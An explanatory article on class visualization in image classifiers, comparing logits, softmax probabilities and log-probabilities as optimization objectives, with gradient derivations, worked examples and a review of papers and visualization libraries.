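# Logits or softmax probabilities: what to maximize when visualizing an image classifier's classes

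## What is a class visualization, and what are logits and probabilities?

A class visualization is an image that a computer builds to get a high score for one chosen class from a trained image classifier. Researchers make these images to see what the classifier has learned about the class. An image built for "bell pepper", for example, often shows several patches of shiny green skin scattered over the frame, but no whole pepper. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), take this as a hint that the classifier has learned local parts of the object. They add that the method itself may cause this, since changing an image pixel by pixel makes it easier to produce many small patches than one coherent pepper.

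Photographs that score highly could serve the same purpose, but they leave it unclear which part of the photo is responsible. A photo of a bird on a branch might score highly because of the bird or because of the branch. An image generated from scratch should contain mainly what raises the score. To generate one, the computer needs a number to maximize, and there is more than one candidate because a classifier computes its answer in two stages.

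### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a colour photograph as a long list of numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three colour values per pixel, so its list has 150,528 entries. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one number per class. The usual version of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in most of this research, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, so a classifier for it returns 1,000 numbers.

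The network's early layers pick out edges and textures, and its later layers pick out larger patterns. To compute a class's logit, the last layer takes a weighted sum of the features from the layer below, using a separate set of weights for each class, and adds a constant.

A logit can be negative and has no upper limit, so it cannot serve as a probability as it stands. The softmax function does the conversion. It takes the exponential of each logit, which makes every number positive, and divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

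p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_c is the logit of class c, K is the number of classes, and p_c is the softmax probability of class c. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook chapter, works through a classifier with three classes:

| Class | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
| Chicken | 2.2 | 9.03 | 0.69 |
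| Dog | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.10 |

The exponentials add up to about 13.09, and 9.03 divided by 13.09 is 0.69. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the class with the highest logit always has the highest probability. Each probability depends on all the logits, because they all contribute to the total.

### Climbing the score

To make a class visualization, one adjusts an image while keeping the classifier's weights fixed, which is the reverse of training. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the idea and named it activation maximization.

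The procedure goes like this. Freeze the trained weights. Start from an image with nothing in it, either random noise or a blank. Run it through the network and read off the output of interest, say the score for "bell pepper". Then compute the gradient of that output with respect to the pixels. The gradient is a list as long as the image itself, and each entry gives the rate at which the output would rise if that one colour value went up slightly. (Backpropagation, the algorithm that also drives training, finds all the entries in a single backward pass.) Change every colour value by a small amount in proportion to its entry, and begin again with the altered image:

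new image = old image + step size × gradient of the output with respect to the image

The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds or once the score passes a threshold. Thousands of rounds are common. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) ran 8,192 rounds for each tissue and tumour class they visualized in a pathology network.

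The climb may not end at the highest possible score, because the score is a complicated function of the pixels and may have many separate peaks. Erhan and colleagues tested for this by starting from nine different random images, and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. But their images were only 28 by 28 pixels for handwritten digits and 12 by 12 for patches of natural scenes. With patches of 20 by 20, the results no longer agreed. The units they visualized were also inside networks trained without labels, so there were no classes to visualize. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the method to the classes of an ImageNet classifier, starting from a blank image and maximizing the logit.

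### Why the result is noise

Following the gradient alone does not produce a recognizable picture when the image is the size of a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues show this in their survey with an image optimized for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the early ImageNet classifier AlexNet. The network classified the finished image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained static.

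Part of the reason is that photographs make up a tiny fraction of the possible images, each of which consists of 150,528 numbers. Training shapes the classifier's scores only on photographs, so a high score on other images may be meaningless. An earlier paper by the same three authors, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), showed how common these meaningless high scores are, partly with a search that uses no gradients. This evolutionary algorithm mutated images at random and kept those that the classifier scored highest. It took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that look like no digit but that a classifier of handwritten digits labeled with 99.99% confidence. The ImageNet classifier was harder to fool. When the algorithm mutated pixels independently, the median confidence across classes was only about 22% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes did reach 99%. When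 it evolved regular patterns, the median rose to 88% after 5,000 generations. The problem is therefore not limited to gradient ascent.

Gradient ascent makes it worse because the gradient itself contains a fine-grained pattern. Many networks shrink the image as they process it by moving a small filter across it in steps of two pixels. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a minimal example in which a 2 by 2 filter, with three weights of 1 and one of −1, moves across a 16 by 16 image in such steps, so that each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. If the output is the sum of all the filter's results, its gradient is +1 for three pixels in every 2 by 2 block and −1 for the fourth. A step of gradient ascent therefore brightens three pixels in each block and darkens the fourth, producing a regular grid unrelated to any object.

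Max-pooling, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small window, has a similar effect because the gradient reaches only the position of that value. The experiments in *Saliency strikes back* (2023) suggest that max-pooling is a primary source of the fine-grained patterns. Networks that used average-pooling instead had clearly less of these patterns in their gradients. The explanation is still incomplete. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert wrote in the Distill article *Feature Visualization* (2017) that they did not fully understand why the patterns form. They thought the patterns were closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that still change a classifier's answer.

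### Image priors

To get a recognizable picture, researchers add an image prior, meaning any penalty, constraint or generative model that keeps the image close to natural ones. In its simplest form the prior is a term that the optimizer subtracts from the score, so that it maximizes

score(image) − λ × penalty(image)

where the number λ sets how much the penalty counts. Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squared pixel values, a norm penalty, which discourages extreme intensities. A smoothness penalty such as total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring the image a little at every step works in much the same way. Both suppress noise, but they also weaken real edges, which are fine detail too. Random jitter avoids a direct penalty. Before each step the program shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random, and a pattern that depends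 on exact pixel positions then fails to build up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted by up to 16 pixels, rescaled by up to 5%, rotated by up to 5 degrees and then shifted again by up to 8 pixels.

Fourier parameterization represents an image as a sum of waves, with broad waves for large areas of light and dark and narrow ones for fine detail. The optimizer adjusts these waves instead of the pixels, with a scaling that stops the narrow ones from dominating. Since this changes only the path the optimizer takes and not the score of any image, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were unsure whether it acts as a prior or merely speeds up optimization. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, turned it into a hard constraint by fixing the strength of every wave at its average over natural photographs and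 letting the optimizer choose only the waves' positions.

The strongest priors are generative models, networks that turn a short code into a realistic picture. The optimizer searches among the codes, so almost everything it can reach looks more or less like a photograph. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a variant that searches for words to prompt the image generator Stable Diffusion. These methods give the most lifelike results, but when a visualization shows a branch under a bird, it may be unclear whether the branch came from the classifier or the generator.

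All of this still applies to newer networks. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports high-frequency artifacts from plain optimization, and the recipe in *SALVE* (2025) combines a norm penalty, total variation and random transformations. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compared methods and found that even the Fourier ones tend to fill the frame with repeated motifs on newer architectures. Instead of maximizing a class score, its own method adjusts the image until the image's features inside the network have the same statistics as those of real photographs of the class.

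### Three things to maximize

Most methods do maximize a class score, and the quantity that the optimization maximizes is its objective. The usual candidates are the target class's logit, its softmax probability and the logarithm of that probability. (The target class is the one that the image is meant to show.) Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula turns the division into a subtraction:

log p_c = z_c − log(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

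The log-probability is thus the logit minus the log of the summed exponentials over all classes, or log-sum-exp. This term behaves like a softened maximum of the logits. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) shows that it is never smaller than the largest logit and never exceeds it by more than log K, which is about 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand. In the chicken example, the largest logit is 2.2 and the log-sum-exp is log 13.09, or 2.57.

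| Objective | Formula | Possible values | Value for "chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | z_c | any number | 2.2 |
| Softmax probability | p_c | between 0 and 1 | 0.69 |
| Log-probability | z_c − log-sum-exp | below 0 | −0.37 |

The standard training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative log-probability of the correct class. Training therefore adjusts the weights to raise the same quantity that a visualization can raise by adjusting the image.

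Probability and log-probability always rank two images in the same order, because a larger number has a larger logarithm. They differ in the gradients they give the optimizer and in how they trade off against a penalty. The logit can rank the images differently. Suppose a second image has logits of 4.0 for cat, 5.0 for chicken and 3.0 for dog. Its chicken logit is more than twice that of the first image, but its chicken probability is slightly lower, at 0.67.

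In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert interpret a class's logit as the amount of evidence for that class, and its softmax probability as how likely the class is given the evidence for every class. This fits how the last layer computes a logit, by adding up the features, each of which counts for or against the class according to its weight. On this reading, the second image contains more evidence for a chicken than the first, but also much more for a cat and a dog, and the probability of a chicken depends on how these amounts compare.

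*Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues, 2026) still treats a logit as evidence for its class, in an application where nobody looks at the images. In federated learning, several organizations train a shared model without pooling their data, and the central server may want to know what each one contributes. For each class in each organization's model, the server starts from noise and maximizes the logit for 200 steps. Ukaye and colleagues use the value it reaches as a proxy for "class-specific evidence". They reason that a model that has seen hardly any examples of a class has not learned its attributes, so no input will push that logit very high. Before comparing organizations, they subtract a baseline, the average logit that the same procedure reaches on the shared model.

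## Why have class visualizations maximized logits since 2013?

Ukaye and colleagues maximize a logit minus a norm penalty. Simonyan and colleagues maximized the same quantity thirteen years earlier, in the first class visualizations of an ImageNet classifier. Networks and image priors have changed a great deal since then, but most people who visualize classes still use the logit. Their usual reason comes from one short paragraph of the 2013 paper.

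### The 2013 procedure

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman trained one convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. It had five layers of filters, followed by a layer of 4,096 units and a final layer that output the 1,000 logits. The network was similar to AlexNet but slightly narrower, and its top prediction was wrong on 39.7% of the validation photographs, compared with 40.7% for AlexNet.

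During training they subtracted the average training image from every photograph. To this network, an image made entirely of zeros therefore stands for the average photograph, which is close to a uniform grey. They started the optimization from this zero image, and at the end they added the average back to get a picture that a person could look at. In between, they used gradient ascent to maximize

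S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the logit of class c for the image I, and λ‖I‖² is the norm penalty, also called an L2 penalty. Because zero means "average", the penalty is a charge for departing from grey. Its gradient pulls each pixel back towards grey with a force proportional to how far the pixel has moved, so colour and contrast survive only where they raise the logit by enough to pay for themselves. The paper describes no other image prior, and it gives no value for λ, the step size or the number of steps.

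"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" (2013) shows images for several classes and points out that a single image combines different aspects of a class's appearance. All of these images were made by maximizing logits. An optimizer can raise a class's softmax probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, so the paper maximizes the logit instead "to ensure that the optimisation concentrates only on the class in question".

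They also optimized the probability, "but the results were not visually prominent, thus confirming our intuition". The paper reports the outcome in that one sentence and shows none of the images. It also omits how many classes they tried, what happened to the logits of the rival classes, and whether they adjusted λ for the new objective.

### A preference from experience

Four years later, in *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also preferred logits because, "from our experience", they gave images of better visual quality. That experience included visualizing every channel of GoogLeNet, a deeper network than the one from 2013, with much better image priors, including random jitter and Fourier parameterization. So the advantage of logits was not limited to one early network with a crude penalty. But the article reports no measurement of it, such as ratings of the same classes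 visualized both ways.

In 2013 the claim was that lowering the other classes' scores *can* raise a class's probability. The Distill article at first goes further, stating that making the alternatives unlikely is often "the easiest way" to raise it. Two sentences later, though, the article calls this only "the standard explanation" and mentions another possibility, that the softmax is harder to optimize through. Lecture slides by Koop (2021) reproduce the passage, including the remark about the easiest way.

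### How a reason became a rule

By 2018, Qin, Yu and colleagues were presenting the choice as an instruction. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, their survey of visualization methods, states that "we are supposed to use the unnormalized activation". They explain that an optimizer can maximize the probability of a class by minimizing the probability of other classes. Simonyan and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2013, but wrote of minimizing the other classes' scores.

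That word matters because probabilities sum to 1, so whenever one class gains, the others together lose the same amount. In the softmax example with the cat, the chicken and the dog, increasing the chicken logit from 2.2 to 3.2 raises the chicken probability from 0.69 to 0.86. The cat probability drops from 0.21 to 0.10 and the dog probability from 0.10 to 0.05, although their logits have not changed. As the survey words it, the objection applies to every increase in a class's probability, even one that comes entirely from more evidence for that class, so only the 2013 wording describes a fault.

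Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) avoid this slip in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. They write out the softmax formula and note that a high probability does not imply a large logit, because the sum over the other classes may be small instead. This is correct, and it is reason enough to maximize the logit if the aim is an image with a high logit. It does not show how often the optimizer raises the probability by lowering the other logits, or whether the image looks worse when it does.

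Zhu and Cangelosi then visualized logits in four ImageNet classifiers. Three were convolutional networks (MobileNet, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2), and the fourth was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. They used a Fourier parameterization with random transformations and ran 1,000 steps per image. All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug", orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly" and yellow-green clusters for "pineapple". But the images differed a lot in quality, so maximizing a logit evidently doesn't guarantee a clear picture. MobileNet's images contained many small copies of the object, and the transformer's were diffuse, without clear outlines.

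The rule also spread to attribution methods, which mark the parts of a given image that affected a classifier's output. The 2013 paper introduced one of these, the saliency map, which displays the gradient of a logit at a particular photograph. Most later methods kept the logit, but this choice is disputed. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives an example using Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions that count towards a class. When Grad-CAM used the logit for "tiger cat", the heatmap wrongly highlighted a boxer dog in the same picture. Using the probability can avoid this error because it takes the rival classes into account.

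### What the software does

Many people who make class visualizations maximize logits because their software does so by default. One example is Lucent, the PyTorch version of Lucid, a TensorFlow library that came out of the work published in Distill. Lucent provides objectives for single neurons, whole channels, directions in a layer and several others, but none specifically for class probabilities. To visualize a class, a user applies one of the general objectives to the network's last layer. Standard PyTorch classifiers output logits and leave the softmax to the training loss, so this objective maximizes a logit. A Lucid notebook on nbviewer, which computes attributions over a million images, also uses class scores from just before the softmax.

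Classifiers in Keras, another popular framework, usually have the softmax built in, so the instructions for Keras tools include a step to remove it. tf-keras-vis' tutorial *Visualizing Dense layer using ActivationMaximization* replaces the softmax with a linear function on the grounds that it "may obstruct" the result, but does not mention rival classes. The tutorial then maximizes the logit for "ouzel", a bird, in the network VGG16, reaching about 81 after 200 steps. A Keras textbook from Packt makes the same replacement before visualizing a leopard. The *Feature Visualization* documentation page for Xplique, a toolbox for explaining networks, recommends removing the softmax without giving a reason. The official Keras examples do not settle whether to maximize logits or probabilities either. *Visualizing what convnets learn* (fchollet, 2020) shows filters from the middle of a network, where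 there is no softmax to remove, and *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* removes the softmax for a heatmap.

One tutorial, *Attention on MNIST (Saliency and grad-CAM)*, does compare results with and without the softmax. This example notebook for the older tool keras-vis trains a small network to about 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, then computes saliency maps for all ten digits, first from the logits and then from the probabilities. Its comment on the second set is "It does not work!", and it gives the familiar explanation that an optimizer can maximize one output by minimizing the others. But computing a saliency map involves no optimizer, only the gradient at one fixed image. The gradient of a probability does depend on the rival classes, so they may have contributed to the failure, but the notebook doesn't test this. It also doesn't compare any class visualizations.

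The PyTorch library torchbearer cites the 2013 paper but follows its method only loosely. Its class visualization tool is meant to reproduce the images of Simonyan and colleagues, and it starts from a zero image and applies an L2 penalty as they did. However, it also accepts a probability as its target, and when the user supplies logits instead, it maximizes the *exponential* of the logit. This is the numerator of the softmax without the denominator, so lowering another class's logit doesn't increase the objective. Without a penalty, the exponential would rank images just as the logit does, but the L2 penalty loses influence as the logit rises, because the gradient of the exponential grows while the penalty keeps its original scale.

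### A definition based on log-probability

A widely used tutorial departs from the rule altogether. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, define the prototype of a class as the image x that maximizes

log p(c | x) − λ‖x‖²

where p(c | x) is the softmax probability of class c for that image. This differs from the 2013 objective only by the log-sum-exp term, which makes high logits for rival classes count against the image. The tutorial does not argue against logits. It even cites the 2013 paper to illustrate what such prototypes look like, mostly grey with a few edges and patches of colour, although those images came from logits.

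What the log-probability offers is a clear meaning for the finished image. Suppose the penalty gives way to log p(x), where p(x) is a model of how probable an image is in the first place. By Bayes' rule,

log p(c | x) + log p(x) = log p(x | c) + log p(c)

The last term is the overall frequency of the class and does not depend on the image. If both models are accurate, maximizing the left side therefore finds the most probable image of that class, the one with the highest p(x | c). A logit cannot simply replace log p(c | x) in this equation, because it is not the logarithm of a probability.

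Montavon and colleagues tried the approach on handwritten digits with a three-layer network and three image priors. The network classified every prototype with full certainty, but only the two priors learned from data gave sharp, realistic digits. The third prior was a plain L2 penalty on the distance from the average image of that digit, so it also supplied some of the digit's shape. The experiment shows that optimizing a log-probability can work on a small problem with ten classes, but it cannot show which objective works better because it includes no logit images.

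### What people saw and what they inferred

Two experienced groups observed that maximizing logits gives better-looking images. They used different networks and different image priors, so their reports are decent evidence even without measurements. Suppression of the other classes is an inferred cause. Checking it would not have been hard, because the classifier computes every logit at every step. If suppression were responsible, the other classes' logits would fall while the probability was being maximized, and the target's logit would rise little or not at all. Neither Simonyan and colleagues nor *Feature Visualization* reports these numbers.

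In 2013 the poor images counted as confirmation that the optimizer was suppressing rival classes, but the penalty on the image, λ‖I‖², could also have produced them. A probability cannot rise by more than 1, so an image can score higher than the grey starting point only if its penalty is below 1. A logit can rise much further. If it rises by 81, roughly the value in the tf-keras-vis example, the penalty can be as large as 81, and with the same λ the image can move up to nine times as far from grey as it could when maximizing the probability. Simonyan and colleagues may have lowered λ when they switched to the probability. If they did not, the penalty alone could have kept those images too faint to be "visually prominent", regardless of the rival classes' scores.

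## How can a class's probability rise without more evidence for the class?

A class's softmax probability is its share of a total, so it can rise either because the class's own logit went up or because the other logits went down. Simonyan and colleagues blamed the second for the poor images they got by maximizing probabilities. This is arithmetically possible, but whether an optimizer does it depends on the gradients.

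### A small example

Suppose a classifier has three classes, and for some image the logits are 2 for the target class, 4 for the leading rival and 1 for the other rival. The exponentials are 7.39, 54.60 and 2.72. They add up to 64.71, so the target's probability is 7.39/64.71, or 0.114. The table shows three ways to increase it.

| Change | Target's logit | Leading rival's logit | Other rival's logit | Target's probability |
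|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.114 |
| Leading rival falls | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.665 |
| Target rises | 4.74 | 4 | 1 | 0.665 |
| Target and leading rival both fall | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0.488 |

Lowering the rival to 0 and raising the target to 4.74 give the same probability, so we can't tell from the probability alone which change happened. If a logit measures the evidence for its class, only the second change adds evidence for the target. When both logits fall, the target's probability more than quadruples even though the evidence for it shrinks. This would matter to Ukaye and colleagues, who use the final logit to judge how much a model has learned about a class. A model trained on very few examples of the class could still give it a high probability if the other logits fell far enough.

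The pattern is easier to see when the softmax formula treats all the rivals as one opponent:

p_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_c − R)))

Here R is the log-sum-exp of the rivals' logits, and the probability depends only on the gap z_c − R. In the example, R starts at 4.05 and the gap at −2.05. In the last row of the table, the target's logit has dropped by 1, but R has dropped by 3, to 1.05. This narrows the gap to −0.05 and raises the probability to close to one half.

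Suppressing the leading rival can raise the target's probability only so far, a limit that doesn't apply to raising the target's own logit. The other rival's logit stays at 1, so the target's probability cannot pass 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Suppression is also less efficient here, since the leading rival's logit had to fall by 4 to produce the same gain as a rise of 2.74 in the target's logit.

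Something similar can happen with real photographs. In *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022), a bird classifier mistook a black-footed albatross for a northern fulmar, with probabilities of 0.221 for the albatross and 0.731 for the fulmar. Wang and Wang used a heatmap to find the areas that favoured the fulmar over the albatross, and blurred them. The albatross's probability rose to 0.835, while the fulmar's fell to 0.002. Blurring destroys detail, so it most likely removed evidence for the fulmar. It may also have removed something that lowered the albatross's own logit, and the probabilities cannot rule this out. When Wang and Wang instead chose the areas with a heatmap based on the albatross's logit alone, blurring reduced the albatross's probability to 0.013.

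The result held when Wang and Wang repeated the test on all the bird photographs for which the classifier's second choice had a probability above 0.1. They measured the second choice's share of the top two classes' combined probability. On average, this share rose from 0.290 to 0.776 with the heatmap that compared classes, but only to 0.406 with the logit heatmap. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, wrote their own code for the same test and got 0.759 and 0.461, respectively.

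### Deriving the gradients

An optimizer changes pixels, not logits, so the next step is to work out how the pixels affect each objective. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the image. Since the log-probability is the target's logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits, its gradient is ∇z_c minus the gradient of the log-sum-exp. The gradient of the log of a sum is the gradient of the sum divided by the sum itself. The gradient of exp(z_j) is exp(z_j) ∇z_j, and dividing exp(z_j) by the sum of all the exponentials gives the probability p_j. Therefore

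∇log p_c = ∇z_c − (p_1 ∇z_1 + … + p_K ∇z_K)

In words, this is the gradient of the target's logit minus the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient of a logarithm, ∇log p_c, is also equal to ∇p_c / p_c, which gives the gradient of the probability at once:

∇p_c = p_c × [∇z_c − (p_1 ∇z_1 + … + p_K ∇z_K)]

The two gradients always point in the same direction and differ only in length. The rival classes influence both in the same way. So if one objective gives good images and the other gives bad ones, with the same starting image and image prior, the reason must be the length of the gradient, not the rivals.

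In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out that if changing a pixel raises all the logits at the same rate, the terms in the probability's gradient cancel, so the gradient for that pixel is zero. The logit's gradient for the same pixel may still be very large.

The weighted average includes the target itself, which hides how much of the gradient comes from the rivals. Collecting the target's terms gives

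∇log p_c = (1 − p_c) × [∇z_c − (sum over rivals s of w_s ∇z_s)]

where w_s is the exponential of rival s's logit divided by the summed exponentials of all the rivals. These weights are a softmax over the rivals alone and add up to 1. In the example they are 0.953 for the leading rival and 0.047 for the other. Wang and Wang call the expression in square brackets the weighted contrast, and they used it to make the heatmap that compared the two birds.

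The factor (1 − p_c) is the rate at which the target's log-probability rises as its logit rises, which is 0.886 at the start of the example. The corresponding rates are −0.844 for the leading rival's logit and −0.042 for the other's. The three rates add up to zero, so raising the target's logit by a small amount has the same effect as lowering every rival's logit by that amount. Lowering a single rival's logit by that amount can never have a larger effect.

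This makes it harder to see why suppressing the rival classes should be "the easiest way" to raise a probability, as *Feature Visualization* describes it. The softmax does not favour suppression over raising the target's logit, so if suppression is easier, the rivals' logits must respond more strongly to changes in the pixels than the target's logit does.

### An image with two pixels

A classifier for images of two pixels, a and b, shows how this might happen. Both pixels start at zero, meaning mid-grey, and the logits are

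- target: 2 + a
- leading rival: 4 + 2a + 2b
- other rival: 1

The logits of a grey image are therefore still 2, 4 and 1. Brightening pixel a raises the target's logit, but it raises the leading rival's logit twice as fast. Pixel a can stand for a feature that both classes share, such as the fur of two similar animals.

An optimizer that maximizes the target's logit brightens a and leaves b unchanged. When a reaches 1, the logits are 3, 6 and 1. The evidence for the target has increased, but its probability has fallen from 0.114 to 0.047.

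The gradient of the log-probability is −0.80 for a and −1.69 for b, so an optimizer that maximizes the log-probability darkens both pixels. Darkening a lowers the target's logit, but it lowers the rival's by twice as much. If a moves to −1 and b to −2, the logits become 1, −2 and 1 (the last row of the table), and the probability is 0.488.

At that point the gradient for pixel a changes sign, to +0.46, while the gradient for b shrinks to −0.05. The leading rival's probability is now so low that reducing it further gains almost nothing. The optimizer starts to brighten a again, and the target's logit rises. Suppression can thus be temporary, ending once the rival's probability is low enough. With 999 rivals, though, another may take the lead as soon as the first one falls, and suppression can start again.

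For a classifier of any size, let r be the weighted average of the rivals' gradients, the term that the square brackets subtract. A small step in the direction ∇z_c − r changes the target's logit in proportion to

‖∇z_c‖² − ∇z_c · r

The first term is the squared length of the target's gradient. The second is the dot product of the two gradients, which is large when the same pixel changes raise both the target and its rivals. The target's logit falls only if the dot product is larger than the squared length. This requires the gradients to overlap and the rivals to respond more strongly than the target, as they do to pixel a.

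Even when the target's logit rises, suppressing the rivals' logits can account for most of the widening gap between them. If the target's gradient and the rivals' average gradient are orthogonal, each contributes to the widening in proportion to its squared length. When the rivals' average gradient is twice as long as the target's, suppression accounts for four fifths of the widening.

The algebra proves that maximizing a class's probability can work by suppressing other classes, and it gives the conditions under which suppression dominates. Whether trained networks meet those conditions depends on how long the gradients are and how much they overlap at every image along the optimizer's path, which only experiments can measure.

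### How the gradient changes as the probability rises

The weights w_s and the factor in front of the brackets both change during optimization. The factor is 1 − p for the log-probability and p(1 − p) for the probability:

| Target's probability | Factor for log-probability | Factor for probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.114 | 0.886 | 0.101 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

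If a classifier gives each of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001 for an image, the gradient of the target's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the unweighted average of all the classes' logit gradients. If the classes respond to different patterns, their gradients largely cancel in the average, so the log-probability has nearly the same gradient as the logit. Wang and Wang saw a similar effect in heatmaps from a classifier of 200 bird species, which barely changed when the unweighted average of the other classes was subtracted.

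Suppressing one rival barely helps in this situation, since even removing it completely would raise the target's probability only from 1/1,000 to 1/999. Removing 998 of the 999 rivals would raise it only to one half, because the last rival would still have the same logit as the target. Raising the target's logit by 6.9 would also bring the probability to one half. Suppression is effective here only if the same pixel changes lower nearly all the rivals' logits without lowering the target's.

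When a class's probability is 0.001, the probability's gradient has the same direction as the log-probability's but is a thousand times shorter. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) compare the gradients of the logit, the probability and the log-probability, and note that the probability's gradient goes to zero as the probability does. They suggest that this small gradient, rather than the rival classes, may be why earlier researchers got poor images from probabilities. The log-probability avoids the problem because its gradient is not multiplied by p, and they used it in their experiments.

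When one rival holds nearly all the probability, however, its weight is close to 1, and the expression in brackets is close to ∇z_c − ∇z_s, the gradient of a logit difference. Lowering the rival's logit by one unit then raises the target's probability almost as much as raising the target's logit by one unit. The three-class example is near this case, with rates of 0.844 for the rival and 0.886 for the target. If the rival's logit also responds strongly to the pixels, most of the increase in the target's probability will come from lowering that logit.

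An image near a boundary between two classes also behaves this way, but the approximation fails when a third class matters. Wang and Wang found such a case in a photograph for which the classifier ranked the groove-billed ani first and the shiny cowbird third. The bird's head counted towards both classes, but more towards the cowbird. A heatmap that compared each class only with its top rival did not show this, but the weighted contrast did.

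When the target's probability approaches 1, both factors go to zero and progress stops, which is called saturation. At a probability of 0.99, the log-probability can rise by only another 0.01, however much evidence the optimizer adds. Almost any image prior then outweighs the objective, so the optimizer may even remove evidence for the target if this makes the image smoother or fainter and leaves the probability close to 1.

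A logit doesn't saturate the way a probability does, so an optimizer that maximizes it keeps adding evidence long after the classifier is certain. For attribution, Lerma and Lucas generally recommend scores from after the softmax. They make an exception for methods like Grad-CAM, mainly because of saturation, since they think methods prone to vanishing gradients may do better with logits.

### Why a blank or noisy image might make suppression easy

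Most class visualizations start from noise or a uniform grey, and training doesn't ensure that all classes are equally likely for such an image. The classifier learned from photographs, and its logits for a grey square depend on the constants in its last layer and on whatever features the grey activates. A few classes may be well ahead of the rest. If so, the starting image is closer to the case of one dominant rival, where suppressing the rival raises the target class's probability most.

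The scores of these leading classes may also be easy to lower, because the image contains no object to support them. In a noise image, the scores may come from accidental fine-grained patterns that a small change can destroy. A grey image has no such patterns, but the optimizer can add features that count against the leading classes. Each class has a negative weight for some features, and a texture that counts against several leading classes would lower all their scores.

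By contrast, strong evidence for the target class should in principle require parts of the object, such as an eye or a wing, which the optimizer has to build up over many steps. This difference may not be large in practice, because the optimizer can also raise a logit with meaningless high-frequency noise. If such noise can easily lower the other classes' logits, it can probably raise the target's easily too. An image prior that removes the noise would prevent both effects.

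It is therefore plausible that suppression is easy at the start, but this depends on the network, the starting image and the prior. If it is true, suppression should be strongest for starting images with a clear leading class and weak for those where many classes are nearly tied, which can be tested.

### Small steps from photographs

Experiments that start from photographs show at least that the rival terms matter in trained networks. Wang and Wang took the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet and nine convolutional networks, and changed each photograph in one, two or ten steps. At each step they moved every colour value up or down by the same small amount, depending only on the sign of the gradient. They compared four directions:

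- the gradient of the correct class's logit
- that gradient minus the plain average over the other classes
- that gradient minus the gradient of the top rival
- the weighted contrast, which is the direction of the probability's gradient

The change to each colour value was limited to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than the difference between two neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The limit stated in the paper was 0.001, but Eriksson and colleagues learned the correct figure from Wang and Wang.

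Eriksson and colleagues repeated the experiment with this limit and confirmed the pattern. Following the logit's gradient increased the logit but did not always increase the probability, and subtracting the plain average made little difference. Subtracting the top rival instead, or using the weighted contrast, increased both the probability and the share of photographs that the networks classified correctly.

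Each step used only the signs of the gradient, so the gradient's length did not matter. Weak gradients therefore cannot explain the difference between following the logit and following the probability. That difference must come from the rival classes. The top rivals also seem to matter much more than the average one, as expected from the formula when a few classes hold most of the probability.

But this does not establish that suppression caused most of the rise in probability. The comparison tracked the correct class's logit, its probability and the accuracy, and a rising probability could reflect a higher logit for the correct class as well as lower logits for its rivals. A photograph also contains evidence for its class from the start, unlike a grey square. And the comparison used ten tiny steps, while a class visualization usually takes thousands.

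### Classifiers without a softmax

Suppression through the formula is impossible if each class has its own independent probability. Some classifiers achieve this by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid for each class:

p_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_c))

This is the same function as in the earlier formula, but applied to z_c alone instead of the gap z_c − R. *Fast Single-Class Classification and the Principle of Logit Separation* (2017) describes the usual way of training such a network, which is to treat every class as a separate yes-or-no question: "Does x belong to class j?" More than one answer can be yes. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) counts this as an advantage when some classes are very similar, as fine-grained categories often are.

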